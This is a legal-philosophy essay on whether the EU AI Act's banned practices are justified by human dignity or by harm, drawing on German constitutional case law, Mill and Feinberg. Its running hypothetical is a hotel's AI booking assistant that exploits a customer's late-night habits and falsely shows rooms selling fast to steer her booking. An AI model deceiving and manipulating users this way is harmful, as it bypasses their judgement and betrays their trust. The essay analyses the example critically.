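# Dignity or harm: two justifications for banning AI practices

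## The EU bans and the two ways of justifying them

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Article 5 bans a short list of practices outright, including harmful manipulation, social scoring (rating people over time by their behaviour or characteristics and treating them worse as a result) and, since 2 December 2026, the use of AI to make intimate images of people without their consent. Two reasons can support such a ban. One is that the practice treats people as objects, which is impermissible whatever the consequences. The other is that it causes people demonstrable harm. Both reasons usually support the same rule, and then it hardly matters which one the legislature had in mind.

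The dignity and harm justifications lead to different conclusions in a case like this one. A hotel chain owns two equally good, equally priced hotels in one city and wants to fill the emptier one. Its AI booking assistant has data from a customer's earlier conversations showing that she stops comparing offers late in the evening and gives in when she believes other people are about to book. So the assistant waits until eleven at night to make its offer, falsely shows that rooms are selling fast and lists the emptier hotel first. She books it, though she would have chosen the other hotel if left alone. She pays what she would have paid anyway, enjoys her stay and never finds out what the assistant did.

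Someone who justifies bans by human dignity objects to this. Human dignity here means the equal standing of every person, which others must respect even when disregarding it would bring benefits. On this view, the chain wronged the customer even though she had a pleasant weekend, because it used her to fill a room, bypassing her judgement when it could have appealed to it.

Someone who justifies bans by harm will ask what the guest lost. She lost no money, her health did not suffer, and the room was as good as the one she would otherwise have had. This view starts from the harm principle, which holds that only preventing harm to others justifies coercing someone. Fining the hotel chain is coercion, so on this view the state has to point to an injury. An intermediate position is that the interference with her judgement was already an injury, however well the booking turned out. But that stretches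 the ordinary meaning of harm and needs its own argument.

### Reasons and elements

The hotel case raises two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether the law has good reason to forbid what the chain did, and the second is whether an authority could prove everything a particular ban requires.

A *justification* is the reason a legislature or court gives for having a rule. An *element* is a fact that someone must establish before the rule applies to a case. A rule's justification need not be one of its elements. For example, the justification for a speed limit is that fast driving kills people, but harm is not an element of the rule, so an officer who stops a driver on an empty road has to prove only the driver's speed.

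Conversely, a legislature might forbid firms to deceive their customers because deceit is contemptuous, but let the authority act only where a customer has lost money. Disrespect would then be the justification for the ban, and harm would be one of its elements. An element that requires actual or likely harm of a given severity is a *harm threshold*. A lawyer can think the hotel chain's conduct wrong for the reason the legislature had in mind and still conclude that the ban does not cover it.

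### The AI Act and its tiers

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) divide AI systems into four categories of risk. Most systems pose little or no risk, and the Act leaves them alone. The Act imposes disclosure duties for chatbots, deepfakes and other cases where the risk is that people don't know what they are dealing with. High-risk systems, which threaten health, safety or fundamental rights, must meet a longer set of requirements. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed those requirements to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Article 5 prohibits the practices in the highest category, whose risk the Act treats as unacceptable.

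The Act's tiers as a whole are based on harm, but the European Commission explains the highest tier at least partly in terms of dignity. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's consolidation of the amended Act, defines "risk" as the probability of harm combined with its severity. By that definition, the top tier should contain the practices with the largest expected harm. The Commission instead describes them as practices "which by their inherent nature violate fundamental rights and Union values", a description that does not depend on how probable the harm is.

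Each ban in Article 5 covers placing a system on the EU market, putting it into service, and using it, except the ban on live biometric identification by police, which covers only use. The bans therefore bind both *providers*, who develop a system or have it developed and supply it under their own name, and *deployers*, who use it under their authority. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an overview from early 2026, notes that Article 5 prohibits practices rather than technologies as such. For example, software that infers emotions from faces is banned in an office but not in a shop.

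The Act does not cover research and testing before a system reaches the market, private individuals acting for purely personal ends, or systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Neither dignity nor harm explains these exemptions very well. Manipulation by an intelligence service is no less degrading than manipulation by a business, and may well be more harmful. The exemptions make more sense given that the Act regulates products on a common market and that the Union's powers do not extend to national security.

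The Commission's guidelines are the fullest official reading of Article 5, but the Commission itself says that they are not binding and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with authority. It published them on 4 February 2025, two days after the original bans began to apply. Versions in all official EU languages followed on 29 July 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. The guidelines do not cover the two bans added in 2026, as Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, points out. The Commission issued separate draft guidelines for those bans on 2 December 2026, open for comment until 8 January 2027. Its press release, *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*, describes the new draft as a complement to the 2025 guidelines, which therefore remain in place. The 2025 guidelines have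 probably carried more weight than such documents usually do, because there was so little else to go on. A year after the bans began to apply, the Future of Privacy Forum found that no authority had announced any action under them.

### What the legislature gave as its reason

EU laws open with recitals, numbered statements that give the reasons for the law and guide its interpretation but impose no duties. Recital 28, the most important one for Article 5, concerns AI as a tool for "manipulative, exploitative and social control practices". It describes these practices as "particularly harmful and abusive" and states that they should be banned "because they contradict Union values". It lists respect for human dignity first among those values, followed by freedom, equality, democracy and the rule of law, and then a series of fundamental rights.

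This wording includes both justifications, but it describes the practices as harmful and gives their conflict with values as the reason for banning them. On a strict reading, then, the legislature banned the practices because of that conflict and mentioned the harm only in passing. But the word "because" is weak evidence for that reading, and the European Union dropped it when it restated the point in the amending regulation of 2026. Recital 10 of that regulation describes the banned practices as abusive and especially harmful, as contrary to some of the Union's values, and as violations of some fundamental rights, without giving any of these descriptions as the reason for the others.

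### The ten bans in Article 5

Article 5 originally contained eight bans. The amending regulation added two more, points (ba) and (bb), both aimed at sexual material. The reasons in the table come from the recitals of the Act and the amending regulation, and from the Commission's guidelines. The other columns follow the current text of Article 5.

| Ban | Reason given | Must an authority show harm? | Does consent matter? | Exceptions |
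|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques | Dignity and autonomy; well-being | Yes: significant harm, actual or reasonably likely | No | None |
| (b) Exploiting vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation | Dignity and autonomy; protection of those most easily harmed | Yes: significant harm, actual or reasonably likely | No | None |
| (ba) Realistic intimate or sexual depictions of an identifiable person | Dignity, autonomy, integrity and private life; lasting psychological harm | No | Yes: explicit consent takes the case outside the ban | Edits that neither expose more nor change the sexual activity |
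| (bb) Child sexual abuse material | Dignity and the rights of the child; risk of normalising sexual violence | No | No | A "without right" defence in national law, for example for criminal investigations |
| (c) Social scoring | Dignity, equality and non-discrimination; exclusion of groups | No, but the score must lead to worse treatment that is out of context, unjustified or disproportionate | No | None |
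| (d) Predicting a person's offences solely from profiling or personality | Presumption of innocence | No | No | Support for a human assessment already based on verifiable facts linked to a crime |
| (e) Untargeted scraping of facial images for recognition databases | Privacy; the feeling of mass surveillance | No | No | None |
| (f) Inferring emotions at work or in education | Doubtful science, discrimination, imbalance of power | No | No | Medical or safety reasons |
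| (g) Sorting individuals by biometric data to infer race, politics, union membership, belief, sex life or orientation | Dignity, privacy and non-discrimination | No | No | Labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired datasets; some categorisation in law enforcement |
| (h) Live remote biometric identification in public places for law enforcement | Private life, the feeling of constant surveillance, freedom of assembly | No; harm matters for the exceptions | No | Searches for certain victims and missing persons, serious threats to life or of terrorism, suspects in listed crimes |

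Only two of the ten bans, those on manipulation and exploitation, have a harm threshold, and they are also the two that the European Commission justifies most plainly by dignity. The Commission says their purpose is to protect human dignity, and in particular to stop AI systems that "reduce individuals to mere tools for achieving certain ends". Someone who thought harm irrelevant could accept that rationale. But a page later the Commission lists the conditions that an authority must establish to apply the manipulation ban, and they include significant harm, with a plausible causal link from the technique through the distorted decision to the damage.

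The hotel chain's practice meets every condition of the ban except significant harm. The chain used an AI system that deceived the customer about the demand for rooms and led her to make a decision she would not otherwise have made. No significant harm followed or was likely to. The guidelines expressly exclude this sort of manipulation from the ban, though other consumer protection laws may apply. So the ban does not protect this customer, even though customers' dignity is one reason for having it.

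The European Union justifies the ban on intimate images on grounds of dignity and autonomy, but also by citing the "potentially serious lasting psychological and other harms" to victims, which is as strong a harm-based reason as any in Article 5. Yet authorities do not have to prove that any victim suffered. The ban requires an absence of consent instead of the significant harm required for the ban on manipulation.

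A sceptic might say the harm threshold shows that the legislature's real concern was harm rather than dignity. If it had cared about people being used as tools, it would have banned the hotel chain's trick as well. This objection has some force, and the Commission, in its own account of the manipulation ban, also refers to protecting people from "significantly harmful effects".

But the inference is weaker than it looks, because a legislature can have good reasons to ban less than its justification would cover. Bans restrict the freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business, and EU law requires such restrictions to be proportionate, meaning that they must not limit freedom more than their aim warrants. The European Union defends the two new bans on this ground, calling them "closely tailored". The Commission wants authorities to read all of Article 5 narrowly because, it argues,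 violations of it interfere most with the freedoms of others and draw the highest fines. A harm threshold is one way to keep a ban narrow, so it need not reveal the legislature's motives for the ban.

The elements of a ban are also poor evidence of its justification. A speed limit is meant to prevent harm, yet an authority can enforce it without proving any. The sceptic infers from a harm threshold that the legislature was thinking of harm. By the same reasoning, the eight of the ten Article 5 bans that lack a threshold would have to rest on something else, such as dignity, when they could be meant to prevent harm, as a speed limit is. Nor does the justification for a ban reliably show what an authority has to prove.

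The exceptions are harder to reconcile with a pure dignity view. Police may use live biometric identification for the listed purposes if they first obtain authorisation (afterwards, in urgent cases), and the decision must take into account how serious, probable and widespread the harm would be without the system. Preventing harm therefore counts in favour of the practice. But if dignity must be respected whatever the benefit of violating it, no amount of prevented harm should justify an exception. So either live identification does not violate dignity in the strict sense, and the ban protects something that governments may weigh, such as privacy, or the legislature used "dignity" more loosely than philosophers and constitutional courts do. The same applies to emotion recognition, which employers may use for safety but not to detect boredom.

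Four questions depend on which justification one accepts. The first is whether a ban on manipulation or scoring should cover conduct like the hotel chain's, which may wrong people without leaving them worse off. The second is whether consent matters. The customer might have ticked a box agreeing to "personalised persuasion", but it is not obvious that this would settle anything. The third is enforcement. The customer never learned what had happened, and an authority would have to prove either how the system affected her judgement or how the booking harmed her. The fourth is whether people who test persuasive AI systems before release should measure how a system influences its users or what happens to those users afterwards.

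## The case for dignity: no one may be treated as a mere object

The dignity view goes back to Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). Kant argued that we must always treat humanity, in ourselves and in others, as an end and never merely as a means, a principle philosophers call the formula of humanity. The word "merely" matters because everyone uses other people as means. A passenger uses a bus driver to get to work, and a hotel uses its guests to pay its bills. Neither is wrong so long as the other person can see what is happening and decide whether to take part.

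One of Kant's examples of merely using someone is a man who borrows money on a promise he knows he won't keep. The lender cannot agree to this, because the trick works only if the lender doesn't know about it. The hotel chain's false claim that rooms were selling fast works the same way. It would not have influenced the customer if she had known it was false, so on a Kantian view the chain wronged her as soon as it made the claim.

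Kant also distinguished dignity from price. We can exchange a thing with a price for something else of equal value, but nothing is equivalent to a person's dignity. If that is right, no benefit to others, however large, can make up for violating it.

Germany's 1949 constitution, the Basic Law, opens by declaring human dignity inviolable and requiring all state authority to respect and protect it. Its drafters had the Nazi state in recent memory, and in Article 79(3) they barred constitutional amendments that would affect this principle. Lawyers still dispute whether Article 1 gives individuals a right. Some think it is only a principle binding the state, since Article 1(3) refers to "the following" basic rights. In the lecture notes *Menschenwürde*, Gärditz (2019) agrees with the majority that it is a right, because its purpose is to protect individuals from degradation.

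Article 1 of the Basic Law doesn't define dignity. In the 1950s the jurist Günter Dürig proposed defining it by what violates it. Under his "object formula", the state violates dignity when it degrades an actual person to an object, a mere means or a replaceable quantity. The Federal Constitutional Court, whose interpretation of the Basic Law is final, adopted the formula and has used it ever since, though not always in the same sense.

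### Why German courts do not weigh dignity

In Germany, the state may limit most constitutional rights if the limit is proportionate. The limit must help achieve a legitimate aim, there must be no milder measure that works equally well, and the gain must justify the intrusion. *Human Dignity and the Downing of Aircraft* (Lepsius, 2006) contrasts dignity with the right to life. The Basic Law expressly allows statutes to limit the right to life, but it has no such clause for dignity. Some other rights, such as artistic freedom, also lack one, but courts still weigh them against competing constitutional values. By contrast, once a court finds that the state has violated someone's dignity, the state cannot justify the measure by its benefits.

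A rule this strict is plausible only for duties to refrain from something. A state can always comply with all of its duties not to degrade people, because refraining from one degrading act never requires it to commit another. But duties to protect people can conflict, and they require the same limited money and police officers. Article 1 imposes both kinds of duty, and the Court treats them very differently.

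In October 1977, the Federal Constitutional Court had to decide at short notice whether to order the government to meet kidnappers' demands. The Red Army Faction, a left-wing terrorist group, had kidnapped Hanns Martin Schleyer, the president of the German employers' association, and threatened to kill him unless the government released prisoners. Schleyer's son asked the Court to order their release. The *Judgment of the First Senate of 16 October 1977* (1977) rejected his application, holding that the state had a duty to protect Schleyer's life but that the government could decide how to do so. The kidnappers killed him two days later.

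This distinction matters for AI because companies as well as states engage in most of the practices that Article 5 of the AI Act bans. The object formula primarily limits what the state may do. The state must also protect the hotel's customer from degrading treatment by others, but it can choose between a ban, a right to compensation and a duty to disclose. So if the chain did violate her dignity, the legislature would have a good reason to ban what it did, but would not be obliged to.

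The absolute rule can still apply to private firms, however. In 1987 the Court upheld a conviction over magazine cartoons that showed the politician Franz Josef Strauß as a copulating pig. It held that artistic freedom must yield where the artist attacks someone's dignity, without weighing the two against each other. A court would first have to find that the hotel chain's misleading booking message is that sort of attack. If it did, the chain could not defend itself by pointing to its freedom to do business.

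### Wiretaps and the requirement of contempt

In 1968 the West German parliament amended Article 10 of the Basic Law, which protects the secrecy of letters and telephone calls. The amendment allowed the state to intercept communications without telling the people concerned, and to replace their access to the courts with review by a special body. The state of Hesse and several judges and lawyers from Mannheim challenged it. Dürig himself gave an expert opinion, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's wiretapping judgment (1970).

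The majority upheld the amendment. It thought that the object formula could only indicate where to look for violations of dignity, because people are often mere objects of the law, since they have to obey it regardless of their interests. To violate dignity, treatment had to call into question a person's status as a subject or show arbitrary disregard for their dignity, and so express contempt for the value that people have as persons. The majority found no such contempt in secret surveillance to defend the constitutional order. As a safeguard, however, the majority struck down a provision that ruled out telling people about the surveillance even when this would no longer endanger its purpose, as the European Court of Human Rights recounted in *Klass and Others v. Germany* (1978).

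Three of the eight judges dissented. Geller, von Schlabrendorff and Rupp (1970) argued that the majority had saved the amendment by misreading it. In their view, its wording plainly allowed the state to withhold notice permanently, which made it void under Article 79(3). They also rejected the contempt test because they thought it would leave dignity to forbid little more than torture, the pillory and the methods of the Third Reich. They held that the state violated dignity simply by disposing of people's rights by official fiat, without their knowledge.

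The outcome of the hotel case depends partly on whether the majority or the dissenters were right. The chain is indifferent to its customer, as firms optimising their occupancy rates usually are, but it has no contempt for her. Her complaint would probably fail under the majority's test, but the dissenters' reasoning would support it if applied to private firms. The Court has since moved some way towards the dissenters. In later judgments it asks whether the state fails to respect the value that every human being has, which can happen without contempt.

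### Life imprisonment

The next case concerned the mandatory life sentence for murder. According to the regional court in Verden, a Berlin police officer who dealt in drugs had shot a 22-year-old addict from behind because the addict was threatening to report him. The regional court asked the Constitutional Court whether the sentence was compatible with human dignity. The casebook extract *Life imprisonment* summarises the regional court's argument that prisoners who knew they would never return to society would deteriorate mentally, and that a mandatory life sentence with no prospect of return would reduce them to mere objects.

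Much of the evidence was about harm. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 21 June 1977* (1977) records conflicting testimony from several experts. Bresser, a forensic psychiatrist who had examined more than 100 prisoners after about 20 years in prison, found that their personalities were typically undamaged. Stark, who ran a prison in Hamburg, thought that a life sentence typically damaged every part of a prisoner's inner life. Few prisoners serving life sentences seem to have died in prison. By the end of 1975, the German states had pardoned 702 of the 1,915 people sentenced to life since the war, and the average time served was about 20 years.

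The judges upheld life imprisonment. Given the information they had and how often states granted pardons, they could not find that it necessarily caused irreparable harm of a kind that violates dignity. But they also held that a prisoner must keep some chance of regaining freedom, and that the hope of a pardon was not enough, so parliament had to set out in law when and how a court could suspend a life sentence.

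Better studies could have overturned the first of these findings, which depends on evidence, but not the second. A prisoner who coped perfectly well with a life sentence would still have had a complaint if the law gave him no prospect of release. So in German law, severe harm can amount to a violation of dignity, but a violation doesn't require harm. Someone who justifies a rule by dignity can therefore consider psychological evidence without switching to a justification based on harm.

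### The core of private life

In 1998 parliament amended the constitution again, this time to let the police bug private homes when investigating particularly serious crimes. Critics called it the "major eavesdropping". The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 3 March 2004* (2004) upheld the amendment but found much of the legislation implementing it unconstitutional.

The judges first limited the object formula, remarking that the idea of treating someone as an object "has its limits" (in a translation published by the University of Texas School of Law). They said that neither being the target of a criminal investigation nor secret surveillance as such violates a person's dignity. But everyone has an inviolable core of private life, in which they can express feelings, reflections and sexuality without fear that the state is listening. The Federal Constitutional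 Court had already described a part of private life beyond the reach of public authority in a 1973 case about a secret tape recording, and in 2004 it drew practical consequences from the idea.

The police must not start listening if they are likely to record conversations from the core of private life. A suspect's words when alone or with close family or confidants are presumed to belong to that core, unless there are specific signs that the suspect will talk about crimes. If the police record such a conversation by accident, they must stop, delete the recording and make no use of it. The Federal Constitutional Court refused to make these rules depend on the seriousness of the offence. It reasoned that there would always be crimes so grave that some people would think solving them more important than a suspect's dignity, and that the Basic Law bars the state from weighing one against the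 other.

Outside the core of private life, the judges did apply proportionality. In effect, they divided privacy into a small area that the state may never enter and a much larger one that it may enter for good reasons. This division helps justify the AI Act's exceptions for live facial recognition by the police, which are hard to reconcile with an absolute rule. A person walking down a street is rarely within the core, so the German approach lets the state weigh the benefits of this kind of surveillance against the intrusion on privacy.

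Two judges dissented, again because they thought the majority had upheld a constitutional amendment by reading into it limits that were not in its text.

### The hijacked aircraft

The hardest test of the doctrine concerned Germany's Aviation Security Act. Parliament passed the Act in response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and an incident in January 2003, when a man in a hijacked light aircraft circled Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank. It allowed the defence minister to have a plane shot down if someone was going to use it to kill people and there was no other way to stop them. Four lawyers, a patent attorney and a flight captain challenged the provision, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's press release *Authorisation to shoot down aircraft in the Aviation Security Act void* (2006).

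The complainants won on two grounds in the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006). The first was that the Basic Law did not let the federal government use military weapons inside the country for this purpose, and the second was human dignity. Lepsius points out that the judges could have stopped at the first. But parliament could have fixed that defect by amending the constitution, whereas it cannot amend away human dignity.

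The judges reasoned that passengers and crew on a hijacked plane have no control over what happens to them. If the state shoots the plane down, it kills them as a means of saving others. It decides on its own authority whether they live, although they are victims entitled to its protection. This treats them as objects and denies them the value every human being has.

Defenders of the law had several arguments, and the Federal Constitutional Court rejected each of them:

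- *People who board a plane accept the risk.* The judges called this a preposterous fiction. They did not say what would follow if the passengers really had consented.
- *The passengers are doomed anyway.* Dignity does not depend on how long a person has left to live, and in practice no one could be sure that they were doomed.
- *The passengers have become part of the weapon.* This argument openly treats human beings as part of a thing.
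- *Citizens must sacrifice themselves for the community if its survival is at stake.* The judges left open whether any such duty exists, since a hijacked plane does not threaten the existence of the state.
- *The state must protect the people on the ground.* It must, but only by means that the constitution allows.

The result is different if only the attackers are on board, because the state then treats them as subjects by holding them responsible for what they have chosen to do. Shooting them down does not violate their dignity, so the ordinary proportionality test applies. The law passed that test because its purpose was to save lives, nothing milder would work as well, and the attackers could save themselves at any time by giving up.

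Some of the judges' reasoning concerned facts. The pilots' association Vereinigung Cockpit told them that fighter pilots can see very little of what is happening inside another aircraft, and that anyone judging the hijackers' intentions would usually be guessing. Lepsius thinks this evidence did much to persuade them. But the decision does not seem to rest only on the risk of killing people by mistake, which is a harm-based concern. The judges considered it inconceivable for the law to authorise such killings, "especially" when the facts are uncertain, which implies that certainty would not have made them permissible. They also rejected on principle the argument that the passengers were doomed, before adding that it would be hard to prove.

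The dignity and harm views are furthest apart here. Suppose that a plane with 100 people on board is about to hit a stadium with 10,000 people inside. If the air force shoots the plane down, the passengers lose a few minutes of life and thousands of others survive. On any ordinary measure of harm, the state should shoot. The Court held that the law may not authorise the state to do so, however many people are in the stadium.

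### Whether the formula decides cases

The usual complaint about the object formula is that judges reach their conclusion by other means and then express it in the language of objects. The aviation case gives this complaint some support. The judges said that the state would be killing the passengers as a means to save others, but the passengers' deaths contribute nothing to the rescue. If the plane had carried only hijackers, the air force would have shot it down in the same way, and the people on the ground would have been just as safe. A surgeon who kills one patient to give that patient's organs to five others needs the victim, whereas the air force would much prefer the passengers to be somewhere else and, strictly speaking, kills them because they are in the way.

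The case therefore seems to rest on a further premise, that the state may not authorise the killing of innocent people to save others. This premise is defensible, but the object formula doesn't establish it, and someone could accept it without relying on the formula. The judges also had to supplement the formula in earlier cases, adding contempt in 1970 and the core of private life in 2004, because the formula alone would have ruled out every tax demand and every police investigation.

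Defenders of the formula have two good replies. The first is that no general legal standard is enough to decide cases by itself. A judge can't work out from the words "reasonable care" how fast one may drive in fog, but after enough decisions lawyers can predict the answer fairly well. The second is that the formula rules out certain arguments even where it doesn't determine the result. Supporters of the Aviation Security Act argued, for example, that the passengers' lives counted for less because they had accepted the risk, were about to die or had become part of the weapon. A lawyer who understands the object formula would know in advance that these arguments would fail.

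The second reply seems right, but it covers only part of the problem. The formula is useful once it is clear that someone's dignity is at stake, because it then rules out the excuses. It is much less useful for deciding whether dignity is at stake, which is usually what people disagree about with a new technology. In the strict sense, the hotel chain used its customer as a means to a booking, but it uses every customer that way. To explain why this customer was *merely* a means, one has to return to Kant's point about deception, or to some other account of what counts as bypassing a person's judgement.

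### Whether dignity is absolute only because it is narrow

A related criticism is that courts can make dignity absolute only because they rarely find that anyone has violated it. Lepsius, drawing on the American scholar David Currie, describes dignity as a flexible concept that produces rigid outcomes. Judges have a lot of freedom in deciding whether dignity applies, but none once they decide that it does. Lepsius traces this problem to a 1975 judgment on abortion, in which the Court tied dignity to the right to life, making most abortion law unconstitutional. The same combination threatened to block legislation on biotechnology and on care for the dying. Some jurists therefore proposed that dignity should come in degrees, for example by growing as an embryo develops. Lepsius welcomes the 2006 judgment because it offers a different solution. He argues that the Court separated dignity from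 life again by going back to how the state treats people, apparently without admitting it or perhaps even noticing.

Under the 2004 judgment, a suspect's conversation with his wife in bed belongs to the core of private life if he tells her that he feels worthless, but not if he tells her where he hid the body. The Federal Constitutional Court explains that whether something belongs to the core depends partly on how far it affects other people and the common good. The public's interest in solving crimes therefore helps determine where the core ends. A critic could fairly say that the judges still weigh privacy against law enforcement, but do so when deciding what belongs to the core.

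Weighing interests once, when drawing a boundary, is still different from weighing them again in every case. A detective who has recorded the first conversation must delete the recording whether he is investigating a burglary or a massacre. Under a proportionality test, the massacre would count as a reason to keep it. Defenders can also accept that an absolute rule has to be narrow, and leave everything else to ordinary rights and proportionality. The prohibition of torture is narrow too, and few people think it would be better if it covered more and allowed exceptions.

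This is a good defence of German constitutional law, but it creates a problem for basing AI regulation on dignity. A misleading message about hotel rooms probably doesn't violate dignity in a narrow sense, so the ban on manipulation would need another justification for all but the worst cases. If dignity is broad enough to cover the hotel chain, it also covers much ordinary advertising, and hardly anyone believes that all of that is impermissible whatever the benefits. One could reply that dignity has an absolute core and a wider area in which it is one weighty reason among others. This is sensible, but in the wider area it gives up the absoluteness that made the dignity view distinctive.

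### Dignity in the AI Act

The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights also begins by declaring dignity inviolable and requiring that it be respected and protected. The AI Act's own references to dignity probably do little to clarify what its bans cover. In *Human dignity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Teo (2025) concludes that dignity's role there is "unclear and inconsistent". Teo is not sceptical of the concept itself, and in *Human dignity and AI*, Teo (2023) explored how it could help with effects of AI that individual rights, such as privacy and non-discrimination, do not address well.

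In *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2024) accept that AI can violate dignity in the sense of the object formula. A system that predicts whether someone will repay a loan or commit another crime uses data about other people to sort that person into a ready-made category, and usually ignores anything else about their situation. But they find that no one has yet developed the concept enough to provide criteria for assessing risks or designing systems. A developer would need to know, for instance, when a system manipulates or humiliates someone, under what conditions people would consent to a certain treatment, and where ordinary scoring ends and social scoring begins. The legislature has already decided this for the practices that Article 5 bans, so the gap matters most for high-risk systems that remain legal, whose providers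 have to assess risks to fundamental rights themselves.

German case law helps less here than one might expect. Judges apply the object formula to one set of facts, after the event and with the parties in front of them, while the provider of an AI system must apply it in advance to millions of people it will never meet. Orwat and colleagues also describe judging people by group statistics as a choice between efficiency and recognition of the individual. That fairly describes a bank's decision, but it presents dignity as something to trade off, and the Constitutional Court says the state may never trade it off.

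They do propose making dignity more usable by defining in advance the conditions under which the law should prohibit fully automated decisions. A prohibition could apply when the firm using the system cannot explain to the people affected which criteria it used and how it weighted them, or when the decision concerns goods that a person needs for a decent life. An authority could check either condition without asking whether anyone had been treated as an object or proving that anyone had been harmed.

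## The case for harm: no ban without an injury that can be shown

The classic statement of the harm principle is John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill meant the principle to protect adults even from people who want to coerce them for their own good. If a man is ruining his own life, his neighbours may argue with him or beg him to stop, but they may not force him.

Mill defended this principle by its consequences, not by appeal to natural rights. He thought people gain more by letting each other live as they see fit than by forcing everyone to live as the rest prefer. He also thought the state could act before anyone gets hurt, as long as there is a definite risk of damage. He would not punish a man merely for being drunk, but he would punish a policeman for being drunk on duty.

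The principle protects companies less than one might expect. Mill called trade a social act, because anyone who sells to the public affects other people's interests. He exempted from society's control only conduct that affects oneself alone, or that affects others with their "free, voluntary, and undeceived consent". The hotel chain deceived its guest, so it can't claim this exemption for its message. Society may therefore consider regulating the message, but a fine needs further justification.

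### What counts as harm

Mill used the word "harm" fairly loosely. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg defined it more strictly in a four-volume work on the limits of criminal law. In the third volume, *Harm to Self*, Feinberg (1986) counts something as harm only if it both sets back a person's interests and wrongs that person by violating their rights. A café that loses its customers to a better café suffers a setback, but nobody has wronged it. Conversely, someone who walks across a field without permission and leaves no trace wrongs the owner but doesn't set back the owner's interests.

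Feinberg thinks that such harmless wrongs are rare and that the harm principle doesn't cover them. The hotel guest seems to have suffered one, unless making up her own mind counts as an interest that the chain set back. In "Harm and Self-Interest", Feinberg adds that bad luck can defeat an interest but only human beings, alone or in organisations, can invade one. So if anything harmed the guest in the legal sense, the chain did, not its booking assistant.

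Feinberg separates the prevention of harm from three other reasons that people give for criminal laws:

- *Offence*: the conduct disgusts or distresses other people without injuring them.
- *Legal paternalism*: the conduct harms the person who engages in it.
- *Legal moralism*: the conduct is immoral, whether or not it harms or offends anyone.

He accepts harm and, within limits, offence, and he rejects the other two. Mill's position is stricter, since it allows only harm.

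A harm theorist would be too quick to dismiss the dignity view as legal moralism, or mere disapproval, because the dignity view always identifies a person whom someone has failed to respect. The best arguments against moralism are about conduct that wrongs nobody, so they don't refute the dignity view. In an earlier chapter, *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, Feinberg considers the idea that punishment sets things straight after a wrong. He finds this natural when there is a victim, but without clear content when two adults have merely done something in private that others think sinful. The hotel guest is a victim in at least one sense, since the chain did something to her in particular and could apologise to her.

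### Why harm theorists think the principle protects liberty

Requiring harm gives the two sides of a dispute something to investigate. Feinberg's example is obscenity. In 1963 the American Civil Liberties Union argued that the state could suppress obscene material only if it created a clear and present danger of a substantial evil, and that the evidence for this was grossly insufficient. Feinberg notes that the organisation would have been willing to change its mind if such evidence had accumulated. He later reasoned the same way about pornography. He rejected the argument that it defames women by degrading them, but he took seriously the argument that it incites rape, and left open a ban if better evidence of incitement appeared. Studies of crime rates could not have settled the degradation argument, which is close to the dignity view.

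The harm principle also allows the harm a practice does to be weighed against the harm of banning it, which the German doctrine of dignity does not. Mill points out that harm can justify interference but does not always do so. Everyone who wins a competitive examination disappoints the other candidates, for example, but society is better off allowing it. Feinberg observes that laws against homosexuality led to haphazard prosecutions, blackmail and degrading police entrapment, and took officers away from crimes with victims. On the harm view, these harms would count against such a law even if the conduct did some damage.

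But Mill worried most about majorities. He asked his Protestant readers to imagine a mainly Muslim country that bans pork because most of its people find eating it revolting. He reminded them that most Spaniards considered Protestant worship an insult to God, and that the Puritans had shut theatres and stopped dancing wherever they had the power. Each of these majorities was sincere, so a reader who wants to object to Spain's ban on Protestant worship, and not only to the beliefs behind it, needs a principle that doesn't depend on which majority is right.

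Mill's most useful example for AI regulation is a prohibition campaigner who claimed that the drinks trade invaded his "social rights", including a right to moral development free from the dangers around him. Mill replied that this amounted to a right to have everyone else behave exactly as they should, which would justify any restriction. A right not to live in a society that degrades people could expand in the same way. German courts have avoided this by asking how the state treated a particular person, but legislatures are under less pressure to be so careful.

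The meaning of "harm" can also be stretched. The English judge Patrick Devlin argued in the 1960s that a shared morality holds society together, so private vice threatens society much as political subversion does. Feinberg reads this as an argument from harm to the public. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that a society needs some shared morality but can survive a change from one to another. If any departure from prevailing morals counted as an injury to society, the harm principle would permit all the bans that Mill wanted it to rule out. The principle therefore restrains majorities only if they have to show the harm they allege.

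### Whether dignity is too vague for AI ethics

Harm theorists often add that "dignity" is too vague to justify coercion. Rueda, Ausín and colleagues (2025), a group of thirteen scholars mostly in philosophy and law, made a version of this complaint in *Why dignity is a troubling concept for AI ethics*, published in *Patterns*. They count six mentions of dignity in the AI Act but find no definition. They report that writers have invoked dignity both for and against robots that care for the elderly. They also find that the word works as a slogan and often stands in for something more concrete, such as equality, autonomy or the avoidance of undue harm. Ruth Macklin and Steven Pinker had earlier attacked the concept of dignity in bioethics on similar grounds.

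Rueda and colleagues also ask what an AI system could do to someone's dignity. If dignity is a worth that every human being has unconditionally, nothing can take it away. Read charitably, the claim that a system violates dignity then means that its owner treats people as if they had none. If dignity is instead a social standing that people can lose, AI could damage it, but critics have to specify the harm. Rueda and colleagues advise writers on AI to make their arguments as concrete as possible.

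Eight months later, *Patterns* published a reply, *Dignity, properly used, could be a useful construct in AI ethics*. Lamberton, Ruster and colleagues (2025) agree that much talk of dignity is sloppy, but think that writers can fix this by specifying which kind they mean and using tested survey measures of whether people feel respected. They deny that autonomy or equality can replace dignity. A system designed only to maximise autonomy, for instance, could leave people very unequal. They compare dignity to socioeconomic status, which depends on income, education and occupation, though none of these can stand in for it.

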